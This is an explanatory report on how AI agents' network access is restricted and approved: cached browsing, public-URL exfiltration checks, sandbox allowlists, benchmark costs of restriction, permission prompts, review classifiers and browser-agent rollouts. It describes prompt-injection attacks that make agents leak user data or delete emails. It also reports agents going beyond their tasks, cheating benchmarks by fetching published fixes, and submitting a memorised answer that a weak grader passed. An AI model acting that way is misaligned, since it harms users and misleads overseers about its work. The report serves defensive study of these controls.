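Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives developers access to AI models, also uses cached pages by default and keeps both searching and page fetching inside Amazon's cloud. According to AWS, if a page isn't in the cache, the model may tell the user or may answer from the best information it has. A confident answer about a specific page therefore doesn't prove that the model read it.

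Since June 2026, the laptop version of Codex has had an "indexed" search mode between cached and live. It sends search queries to the live web but lets the agent open only pages that OpenAI's server approves (Vaughan, 2026, *Indexed Web Search*). Users can narrow the approved set with their own list of domains but can't add to it. Vaughan rates the risk of prompt injection as low in this mode and high in live mode, based on the design rather than on tests. The short descriptions in search results can still contain hostile text.

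OpenAI first offered ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which includes cached browsing, to organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is for a small group of people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams, and that most users don't need it.

The setting is meant to turn off entirely any feature that OpenAI can't firmly guarantee won't leak data. Besides agent mode, it disables deep research (long, automated web investigations), file downloads, and network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor. Users can still upload files, generate images, use memory and share conversations. They can also turn the setting off for a single chat, according to OpenAI's guide. This is convenient, but a personal user's protection then depends partly on whether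 they turn the setting off when it gets in the way.

Connected apps, such as email or file storage, are the most complicated part. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps where these conflict with its protections. In larger organisations the administrators choose which apps and actions to leave on, and OpenAI gives them advice on the risks:

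- Untrusted apps are high risk, whether the agent is reading or writing.
- Writing through a trusted app is also high risk if an outsider might see the result.
- Writing where only trusted people can see the result is medium risk.
- Reading through a trusted app is medium risk too, but safer than writing. It doesn't create anything an attacker could see, though it can supply the data for a leak elsewhere.

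This ranking depends more on who can see an action's result than on how the action looks to the user. The user clicks the same button to comment on a private document or a public one, but an attacker can read only the public comment.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change Codex's network access. Someone who uses ChatGPT and Codex with the same sensitive files has to restrict them separately. OpenAI also warns that data could still leak through permitted apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

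### Pages whose exact address is already public

Cached copies don't help with this morning's news. For live pages, OpenAI wanted a rule that would stop ChatGPT from sending data out in a web address but wouldn't limit it to a short list of sites. A short list would produce frequent warnings, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published in January, sets out a check on the exact address:

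1. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to load a page or image automatically, the system compares the full address with that record.
3. If the address matches, the agent loads it.
4. If it doesn't match, the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation and lets them decide.

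Suppose an attacker writes a web page that instructs the agent to add the user's email address to the end of a link and open it. The resulting link is almost certainly not in the crawler's record, because it didn't exist before the conversation. The check therefore stops the automatic request, even if other pages on the attacker's site are in the record.

The check also makes redirects less dangerous. A site can still forward the agent somewhere unexpected, but an address that was public before the conversation contains nothing about the user for the site to pass on. With a domain allowlist, the original link could contain private data, and the approved site might forward it.

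OpenAI promises only that this system aims to prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The company doesn't promise that a page is true, honest or free of hostile instructions. A well-known scam page could pass, because the system checks whether the address is public, not who owns it.

Even the narrow promise isn't absolute. OpenAI writes that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data, so a private link that someone once posted publicly could still pass the check. The user can also approve an unverified link after seeing the warning, and the agent's choice of which public pages to open can itself reveal a little information. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in 2023 calls the check a significant improvement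 but warns that small leaks remain possible.

Anthropic has a related rule that Claude can't make up a web address and open it with its browsing tool. In the chat app, Claude can open only exact addresses that the user typed or that came from a web search. Until recently it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, as Willison reported in July 2026. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

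OpenAI checks whether an address was public independently of any conversation, while Anthropic checks how it entered the current one. Anthropic's approach can work for a new page that no crawler has found. But it depends on knowing which text came from the user, and Willison pointed out in 2025 that many applications built on Claude's API paste outside content into the user's messages. In those applications, an attacker's link could count as one the user supplied.

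### The open web and logged-in sites

Some tasks need sites that nobody can list in advance. An agent tracing an obscure error might have to read several forums and a manufacturer's website, then test its fix against an outside API. Codex cloud, Claude Code on the web and Kiro have a setting that permits any domain, and Copilot users can turn off the firewall. OpenAI labels network access in Codex "Elevated Risk".

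Even with full internet access, outbound traffic from Claude Code on the web passes through a proxy that limits request rates, filters some content and records hostnames. This may help with abuse and later investigations, but any data the agent can read could still go to a server that nobody has approved.

Most websites treat an agent on the open web as an anonymous visitor. Once it logs in to the user's account, it can see the user's messages and orders, and the site treats its clicks as the user's own. The user can then delegate whole errands, such as finding a flight, booking it and emailing the itinerary to a colleague.

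It also means that an attacker may not need an outside server. The hijacked agent could transfer money within the user's bank or send a message from the user's own email account. The browser maker Brave has warned that asking an agent to summarise a Reddit post could start such an attack if the user is signed in to other accounts. A domain allowlist gives little protection here because the user wants the agent to reach the bank and the email service. Chrome therefore distinguishes between sites its agent may only read and sites where it may also act.

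Actions that seem private can also have public effects. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that such an email could include images from an outside website, and that opening it could send data to that site. Skipping approval for these emails was risky because of what the email program could do when the user opened them.

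### Products that start open

Sandbox services often start with more network access than the coding agents above, which mostly start with limited access. E2B, for example, rents isolated machines to developers who build their own agents, and every machine has outbound internet access unless the developer restricts it. This default is probably convenient for customers whose software needs many different connections, but it also means an agent can have access to the open web because its developer never looked at the network settings.

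E2B does offer allowlists, although a few of its rules could surprise someone used to other products. According to E2B:

- Filtering by domain works only for ordinary web traffic on the two standard ports. For anything else, the developer has to write rules using numerical addresses.
- Adding a domain to the allowlist also permits all traffic to Google's public DNS server, so that programs can look up names. This may leave the DNS route for leaking data open. The developer can choose a different server or permit none.
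- If one rule permits an address and another denies it, E2B permits it. Codex does the opposite.
- Changing the rules on a running machine replaces the whole set. An empty update removes every restriction, which presumably returns the machine to open access.

Blocked connections can also appear to succeed, because E2B's firewall accepts a connection before checking whether it is allowed. A test that checks only whether a connection opens would wrongly indicate that the firewall had failed, so the tester has to look for a reply from the destination.

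An earlier version of Docker's sandboxes permitted traffic to any public website by default. Now, according to Docker's *Local policy*, the command-line program prompts the user to choose a starting policy before it runs a sandbox. "Open" permits everything, "Balanced" permits common development sites, and "Locked Down" blocks everything the user hasn't allowed. This step takes a few seconds and at least makes open access the user's choice.

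Defaults can also differ within one company. OpenAI's Codex on a laptop searches cached pages by default. In the company's API for building agents, web search is off until the developer adds it, and then uses the live internet unless the developer chooses cached pages, according to OpenAI. A developer who moves a task from Codex to the API and adds web search could therefore give the agent live internet access without meaning to.

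### Connections that the setting doesn't cover

An access level may cover less than its name suggests. For example, Copilot's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't apply to the steps that prepare the machine, or to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It also works only inside GitHub's system for running automated jobs. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that it isn't a complete security solution.

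Claude Code on the web has a similar gap for its connectors, the MCP tools that link it to other services. Their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's network, so a connector works even if its host isn't on the allowlist. Someone who wants the agent to reach only package registries has to choose a suitable network level, remove unneeded connectors, and check which repositories are attached.

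## How much useful work does restricted access cost?

Coding agents finish fewer tasks under tight restrictions, and their work costs more. The most detailed measurements come from Boundary-Bench, in which Davidovich and colleagues gave agents the same tasks at three levels of restriction.

They tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs done in a shell, such as compiling old software or setting up a web server. Each pair attempted every task three times at each level:

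- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights and unrestricted network access.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, and the network stays open.
- **Strictest:** the agent can also reach only 205 permitted domains, most folders are read-only, and it has no way to regain administrator rights.

Under the strictest policy, every pair's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose, by 16% to 167%. The table shows four of the pairs and the average of all 12, with the cost of one pass through the 89 tasks.

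| Model and harness | Open | Non-root | Strictest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0%, $46 | 73.0%, $82 | 74.9%, $123 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9%, $46 | 72.3%, $50 | 74.2%, $59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9%, $13 | 56.6%, $14 | 53.9%, $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4%, $114 | 60.3%, $136 | 55.1%, $138 |
| Average of all 12 | 73.7%, $83 | 61.4%, $94 | 59.4%, $110 |

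Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. With open access, it and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar success rates and costs. Under the strictest policy, they still succeed about equally often, but Grok costs twice as much. A company that restricts its agents should therefore compare models under its own restrictions. With only three attempts per task, small differences between pairs don't mean much.

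### Seven impossible tasks

Some of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest policy made certain tasks impossible. The researchers identified these tasks by first replaying Terminal-Bench's own solution to each task under that policy. Fifty solutions still worked, and for another 32 tasks they wrote a new solution that obeyed the rules.

That left seven tasks that the policy blocks by design. Six of them require the agent to write to a read-only folder, for instance by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. Only the seventh is impossible because of the network rule alone. The agent has to find the number of tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Hugging Face isn't on the allowlist, and no permitted site has a copy of the dataset.

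Thirteen restricted runs of that task passed anyway. In one that the researchers describe, the proxy refused the download and the agent counted nothing, but it still submitted the correct number, which the model may have memorised. The run passed because the grading script checked only that the number was in the answer file. An agent cut off from its data can evidently still submit an answer that looks finished, and outside a benchmark that answer might well be wrong.

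Excluding the seven impossible tasks reduces the loss of success to between 2.4 and 13.5 points and also lowers the bill. Grok 4.5 spent about $48 per pass on those seven tasks under the strictest policy and about $1 with open access, based on the difference between the paper's two cost tables.

The headline figures also overstate the loss slightly because some grading was unfair. In one task, agents had to produce a working build of the database program SQLite. They built it in a folder they could write to, but the grader checked for it only through the administrator's settings. Correcting the check raised the success rate on that task under the strictest policy from 0% to 81%.

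### What agents did when a request was refused

The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions. An agent that tried an unlisted domain got a 403 error with no explanation and had to work out why.

Under restricted access, overall success on the 82 possible tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and runs that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents still rarely gave up, with early stops rising only from 2.4% to 2.7%. For the pairs using Codex, most of the added failures were wrong solutions, while the open-weight models accounted for most of the extra timeouts.

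When access was blocked, agents usually looked for a workaround. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 records to find out what caused the extra cost. Nearly all of it came from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source code or finding substitute data. The median cost of compiling a program called CompCert nearly tripled, though the success rate stayed at 84%. The cost of training an image classifier tripled, and the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

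Agents can also work around a block, produce correct results and still fail the task. One task needs a package for the statistical language R, and in 31 of 36 runs the proxy refused requests to R's main download sites. The agents tried mirrors until they found the package in a permitted operating-system repository. Their statistical estimates were almost always correct, but every run failed because each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it.

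In the 2,051 strictest-policy runs with complete records, 5,250 of the 5,800 blocked actions were network requests. About a quarter of the runs had at least one blocked network request, and those runs averaged 10.5. By the researchers' rough matching, 62% of these requests went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, so some of these repeats probably weren't the model's decision. By contrast, agents that hit a read-only folder didn't retry the same write, where the error looks more final than a failed download.

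### How much of the loss comes from the network rule?

Boundary-Bench doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the network rule, because the strictest policy changed network, file and privilege rules together. The averages suggest that the network rule wasn't the main cause. Success fell by about 12 of the 14 points when agents lost administrator rights, while the network was still open.

The two-point drop may understate the effect of the network rule. A task that already fails for lack of administrator rights can't fail a second time, so the size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. Among the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the network rule alone had broken the original solution in six and had contributed in another 11. The average cost also rose more in the second step than in the first.

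The allowlist is a generous one among the many that a company might choose. Davidovich and colleagues adapted it from the default list for Claude Code on the web, and some of their own solutions depend on its broad amazonaws.com entry. For example, when a task needed a model from Hugging Face, they fetched an identical copy from an old Amazon storage address. A company with a narrower list would probably find more tasks impossible.

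Other studies come closer to changing only the network rule, but they mostly measure how often agents look up published fixes, as the Avalon-M1 agents did. Liu and Han (2026) discarded their early web-access runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* because 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix from GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those results held up.

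Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* is more informative about honest work. Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, reran the original SWE-bench Pro with network access limited to package registries and the project history removed, since that history can contain the fix. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If the restrictions had made ordinary bug fixing much harder, Opus 4.6's score should have dropped substantially too, so most of the newer models' drop probably came from blocking cheating.

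Islo Labs' *reward-hack-bench* varies only the network policy. With an open network, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on every attempt, and a suitable policy ended the cheating without reducing honest solutions. However, the test has only eight tasks, and their prompts deliberately point the agent towards the published answer.

An agent without network access can't complete a task that requires sending something. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a small local model in a sandbox with no network. It succeeded on harmless tasks in 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, and every failed run had to upload a report. The amount of useful work lost to a network restriction therefore depends heavily on how much of the agent's work needs a live connection rather than just files that someone could have supplied beforehand.

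### Recovering the work without widening access

Supplying those files beforehand seems to work very well for bug fixing. Dan and colleagues gave agents a prepared container for each task and limited their network access to the model. Eleven systems each solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the 642 tasks. Terminal-Bench is harder to prepare for because the task is often to install and configure software.

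Some network dependencies are easy to overlook. The search tools in OpenCode, a coding harness, download a program the first time an agent uses them. This download fails offline, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance.

If nobody can predict which packages an agent will need, an operator can run a package proxy or mirror. The training sandboxes in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) connect out only through a tunnel to the trainer and a package proxy that requires authentication. A fixed cache is more restrictive, because it contains only the versions someone thought to save. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), Ding, Tong and colleagues tested a cache built from the packages in each task's official solution. With this cache, 6 of 15 correct patches failed because they used other packages or versions, and all six passed once the researchers added those. The researchers had picked tasks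 where this was likely, so the share would be lower in general. Still, a cache should cover the versions that agents request, which the operator can find in the proxy's log.

Telling the agent why a request failed is cheaper still. There is no good test of this for network requests, but there are a few for tool calls:

- In *MetaPermit* (2026), researchers reran 70 attack cases in which a policy had blocked a tool call. When the agent got the reason, it went on to complete the user's task after 50% of denials, against 32.5% with a generic refusal and 35% with none. It was also less likely to run into a second refusal. None of the attacks succeeded when the agent got the reason, so the explanation doesn't seem to have helped the attacker.
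- In *LEANGUARD* (2026), explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models, and the share of denied actions that agents recovered from rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall success rose by only two points, which could be chance.
- *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a refusal that named the missing fields. One model sent the same faulty call four times anyway.

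Explanations probably prevent some wasted attempts, at least by models able to use them, but they can't supply a missing package. A useful message for a network refusal would include the name of the permitted mirror and the fact that the rule is permanent for this session. It would be better still to mention the restriction in the instructions, before the agent starts. Dan and colleagues did this for a few of their tasks, adding facts such as the absence of a network.

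When the agent has to send something, the operator can let a separate program send it. In Singh and Srinivasa's test, this restored the uploads, but it also delivered secrets that a hostile instruction had added to them, because the program checked only the destination. A rule specifying the exact permitted content stopped both test attacks but also rejected uploads with harmless formatting differences. A version that ignored those differences allowed the harmless uploads and still blocked the attacks, though the researchers ran it only four times. Such rules suit a status report with a fixed format much better than an email.

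Finally, operators can find the tasks that a policy will make difficult before running an agent on them. In Boundary-Bench, success rates fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on tasks whose original solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, success rates fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs rose to about 2.6 times those under open access. A company won't have an existing solution to check for most of its work, but it can replay completed jobs under the proposed rules or log what those rules would have blocked.

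Jobs that turn out to be impossible should go to a person or to an environment with the right access. Leaving them in the queue wastes money and gives the agent a reason to probe its sandbox. Difficult but possible jobs may just need a longer time limit, since timeouts made up about 59% of the failures that the strictest policy added.

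## Who approves a new destination while the agent is working?

When an agent requests a site that isn't on its allowlist, the decision can go to the user, an administrator, a second AI model or a fixed rule. Most products use more than one of these.

### The user

If a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to reach a new domain, the sandbox blocks the request and notifies the user. According to Anthropic, the user can then deny the request, allow it once, or change the settings to allow it permanently. The user is also the default approver in Codex.

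The person who set the task often knows best whether it needs the site, but asking them is slow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Those who had to approve every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or roughly eight seconds each. An agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer.

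Sandboxing reduces permission prompts because the agent can run commands inside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in its internal use. That figure covers all prompts, not just those about network access, and it doesn't show whether people answered the remaining ones more carefully.

People often approve frequent prompts without really reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

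Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers missed five in six dangerous commands near the start. They may have cared less because the project wasn't their own. Prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A prompt that names a new domain is similarly hard to judge if it doesn't include what the agent will send there or the reason for connecting. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

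People seem to do better with fewer and clearer questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Yan's participants got plain-language descriptions, and when every action needed their approval, they blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, though the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

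Developers know they don't always read permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching the work instead of reading the prompts.

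Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In another of Yan's groups, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan had to recruit extra people for the rule-setting group, and each participant's rules determined which prompts they got.

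### The administrator

An administrator can take the decision away from the user. In Claude Code, the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting makes the sandbox block every domain that isn't on the company's managed list, without prompting the user.

An allowlist blocks unlisted sites immediately, but the agent can't use a legitimate new site until someone edits the list. This works well for predictable tasks, since nobody can approve a bad site just to dismiss a prompt. It works badly for research, where the agent often can't know which site it needs until it has read another one.

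Administrators can also control who else may approve requests. They can turn off Claude Code's model-based approval, called auto mode, and restrict which reviewers Codex may use. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own files can't turn on auto mode. Otherwise, a stranger who wrote the project could choose what approves the agent's requests.

### A fixed rule

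Software applies the administrator's list as a fixed rule. A fixed rule can also decide whether to allow an unlisted site by checking some property of the site. Chrome, for example, restricts web addresses written by its agent's model to ones that are already public.

Fixed rules are fast. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy that controls an agent's access to tools. Its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds, and it made unauthorised tool calls impossible by design. When the only control was a list of permitted tools in the model's instructions, three models still chose forbidden tools in 4% to 37% of 200 adversarial tasks. Two of the three were small, so today's strongest models may follow such a list better, but the proxy's protection doesn't depend on the model. A network proxy with an allowlist works on the same principle.

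A fixed rule based on a list of approved sites usually can't account for the agent's task, so it will block a harmless site that isn't listed and allow a harmful upload to one that is.

### A second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic made it the default for several paid plans in August 2026, and it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

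1. Low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, skip the review. Most shell commands and requests for web pages go to the second model, called a classifier.
2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approvals go back to the user.

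The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the web pages and other content the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach the classifier. It also removes the agent's messages, so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

In Anthropic's published tests, auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its task. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine cases. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

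When auto mode missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Vague instructions make this worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because edits to project files skip the classifier. The test was meant to be hard and dates from April 2026, so it doesn't show how often the current version makes such mistakes in ordinary work.

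Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, including sending secrets to outside servers. This should help in cases like the February phishing exercise, where the user appeared to consent.

Codex's auto-review handles requests to cross the sandbox boundary, including blocked network requests and browser-tool visits to new websites. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the proposed action, and relevant tool outputs. Those outputs may help it trace where a suspicious link came from, but they can also expose it to hostile text. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

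*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 720 needed review, and the automated reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to steal data or run hostile code. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) still found ways to mislead the reviewer.

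It is hard to tell which product has the better reviewer. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with auto-review and none against Claude Code in auto mode. But the products also ran different main models, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

Sending doubtful cases from the model to the user may not add much protection. In a third group in Yan's study, a model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, which could have the same weakness, especially late in a long session.

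### A shopping task that needs a third site

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a vacuum-cleaner filter for under $30. The agent already has access to a large retailer and the manufacturer's website. The retailer has sold out, but the manufacturer links to a small dealer that has the filter in stock. A fake customer review on the retailer's site links to a fraudulent shop that collects card details.

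The table shows how each decider would probably handle the two possible third sites. The fixed rule in this example lets the agent read any page whose exact address is already public, but lets it fill in forms only on the first two sites.

| Decider | Genuine dealer | Fraudulent shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Approves after a short wait | May approve if the shop's name looks plausible |
| Administrator | Refuses until someone adds the dealer | Refuses |
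| Second model | Approves, because the visit fits the task | May approve for the same reason |
| Fixed rule | Lets the agent check the price but not order | May let the agent read the page but not enter card details |

The user could catch the fraud by looking up the shop, but might not bother when buying a cheap filter. A second model that can't read the retailer's page couldn't detect that the link came from a customer review. An administrator's list would suit a company that always buys from the same suppliers, but most households don't have anyone to maintain one.

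The fixed rule seems like a good compromise for this task. The agent could find the dealer and report the price, and the user could place the order. The rule would be much less suitable for someone who wanted the agent to do the whole errand.

### How Chrome combines the deciders

Chrome's agent, called auto browse, handles this kind of errand. Google launched it in January 2026 for tasks such as shopping and comparing travel prices, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. Its security design includes Agent Origin Sets, which limit the sites an agent can use for each task. An origin is roughly a site's address without the path to a particular page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains the full design, which would apply to the filter like this:

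1. The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes the sites it needs. A separate gating function decides which are relevant to the task.
2. Chrome puts the relevant sites into two sets. The agent can only read the sites in the read-only set, perhaps including the manufacturer's. It can also click and type on those in the read-writable set, such as the retailer's.
3. Chrome withholds content from all other sites, including unrelated adverts embedded in an approved page. The agent can pass information only to read-writable sites.
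4. When the planner wants to open the dealer's site, a version of the User Alignment Critic, another separate model, checks whether the site is relevant before Chrome adds it.
5. On the dealer's site, the critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It can reject an action and tell the planner why. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.
6. Before paying, the agent tries to pause so that the user can approve the purchase or complete it.

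Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password.

The gating function and the critic receive no web content, so a hostile page can't give them instructions directly. The critic gets only metadata about the proposed action. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, but argues that its job is also simpler.

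In the filter example, a hijacked planner might propose opening the fraudulent shop, and the critic, lacking that context, might approve because visiting a shop fits the task. The user's confirmation before payment would then be an important safeguard, but it would work only if the user noticed that something was wrong.

Chrome first shipped a simpler version of this design that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker doesn't explain how that version treated sites the agent only needed to read. No public source seems to confirm that Google has since added the read-only set. Google Cloud later described auto browse as limiting the agent to sites strictly relevant to its task, which could fit either version.

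### How long an approval lasts

An approval for the dealer's site could cover one request, the whole shopping session or every future task. In Codex, after auto-review denies an action, the user can approve only that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

Claude Code lets users allow a request once or permanently approve a domain, which also covers future tasks. None of the three choices in its sandbox documentation is an approval that lasts until the end of a task or for a week.

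Chrome's design tracks the site sets separately for each session, which should keep the dealer's site from carrying over to an unrelated task. However, approvals tied to a session can still last longer than users expect. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested Claude Cowork in May and June 2026. New sessions didn't inherit folder access, but old sessions still had it when the researchers reopened them. The researchers found no way to revoke the access permanently except through the operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app.

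Researchers often neglect revocation in their prototypes too. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions.

Users often grant permanent approval for a temporary need because choosing "always allow" ends the interruptions immediately. Removing the approval later takes effort, and the user may never get a reminder to do it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

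These approvals can be much broader than the original request. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal Codex users had allowed every command starting with "python", which lets the agent run almost any code. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that launches another copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

Turning on a stricter mode doesn't necessarily remove old permissions. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules as broad as the Python one but leaves them in the settings file, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

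Even a single approval can affect later decisions if a second model treats it as evidence of what the user wants. Some of auto mode's mistakes happened because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may have approved out of fatigue.

Approvals would be safer if they expired by default when the task ends. In the shopping example, the agent would lose access to the dealer's site once the order went through. The user could still add the site to a permanent list later, when no agent was waiting for an answer.

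## How did companies widen access for browser agents?

In 2025, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic released agents that work in a web browser, and Google followed in January 2026. All four started with a limited group of users. Browser agents are hard to introduce gradually because they are most useful on sites where the user is already logged in, which is the widest level of access. Restricting them to a short list of harmless websites would have removed most of their usefulness, so the companies mostly limited things other than which sites the agents could visit.

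### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic launched its browser extension on August 26, 2025, for 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. Claude could read pages, click and fill in forms, using the subscriber's existing logins. Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

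Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. New safeguards, including better instructions to the model and a block on some categories of website, reduced the rate to 11.2%. Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as attacks that use form fields people can't see. The safeguards reduced the success rate of those attacks from 35.7% to zero.

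Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode. By default, Claude asked before it published anything, bought anything or shared personal data. The 11.2% figure is therefore probably higher than the risk to a tester who kept the default settings and read the permission prompts.

Anthropic wrote that it wanted to get attack rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it didn't set a number. It then expanded the pilot to 10,000 users on September 16 and to everyone left on the waitlist on September 29, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). The notes for both dates list new features, such as working across several tabs, but no new attack rates.

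On November 24, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and published new attack success rates. It had built an automated attacker that tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each test environment. With the latest safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model. The rate for Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default model in October, was 2.4%. The same update gave Claude more independence by letting users approve a plan for it to carry out without further prompts, or schedule tasks to repeat automatically.

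On December 18 Anthropic extended the beta to every paid plan and gave company administrators allowlists and blocklists. The general release in August 2026 therefore added no new plans. Its main change was automatic approval, which users can switch off. This feature uses the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no test attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with the full safeguards, and that 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published comparable browser figures for its newer models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

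### Why the attack rates don't form one curve

It is tempting to read 11.2%, 1.4% and 0% as one steady improvement, but the results for Opus 4.5 show why that's wrong.

| Published | Model | Attacks | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
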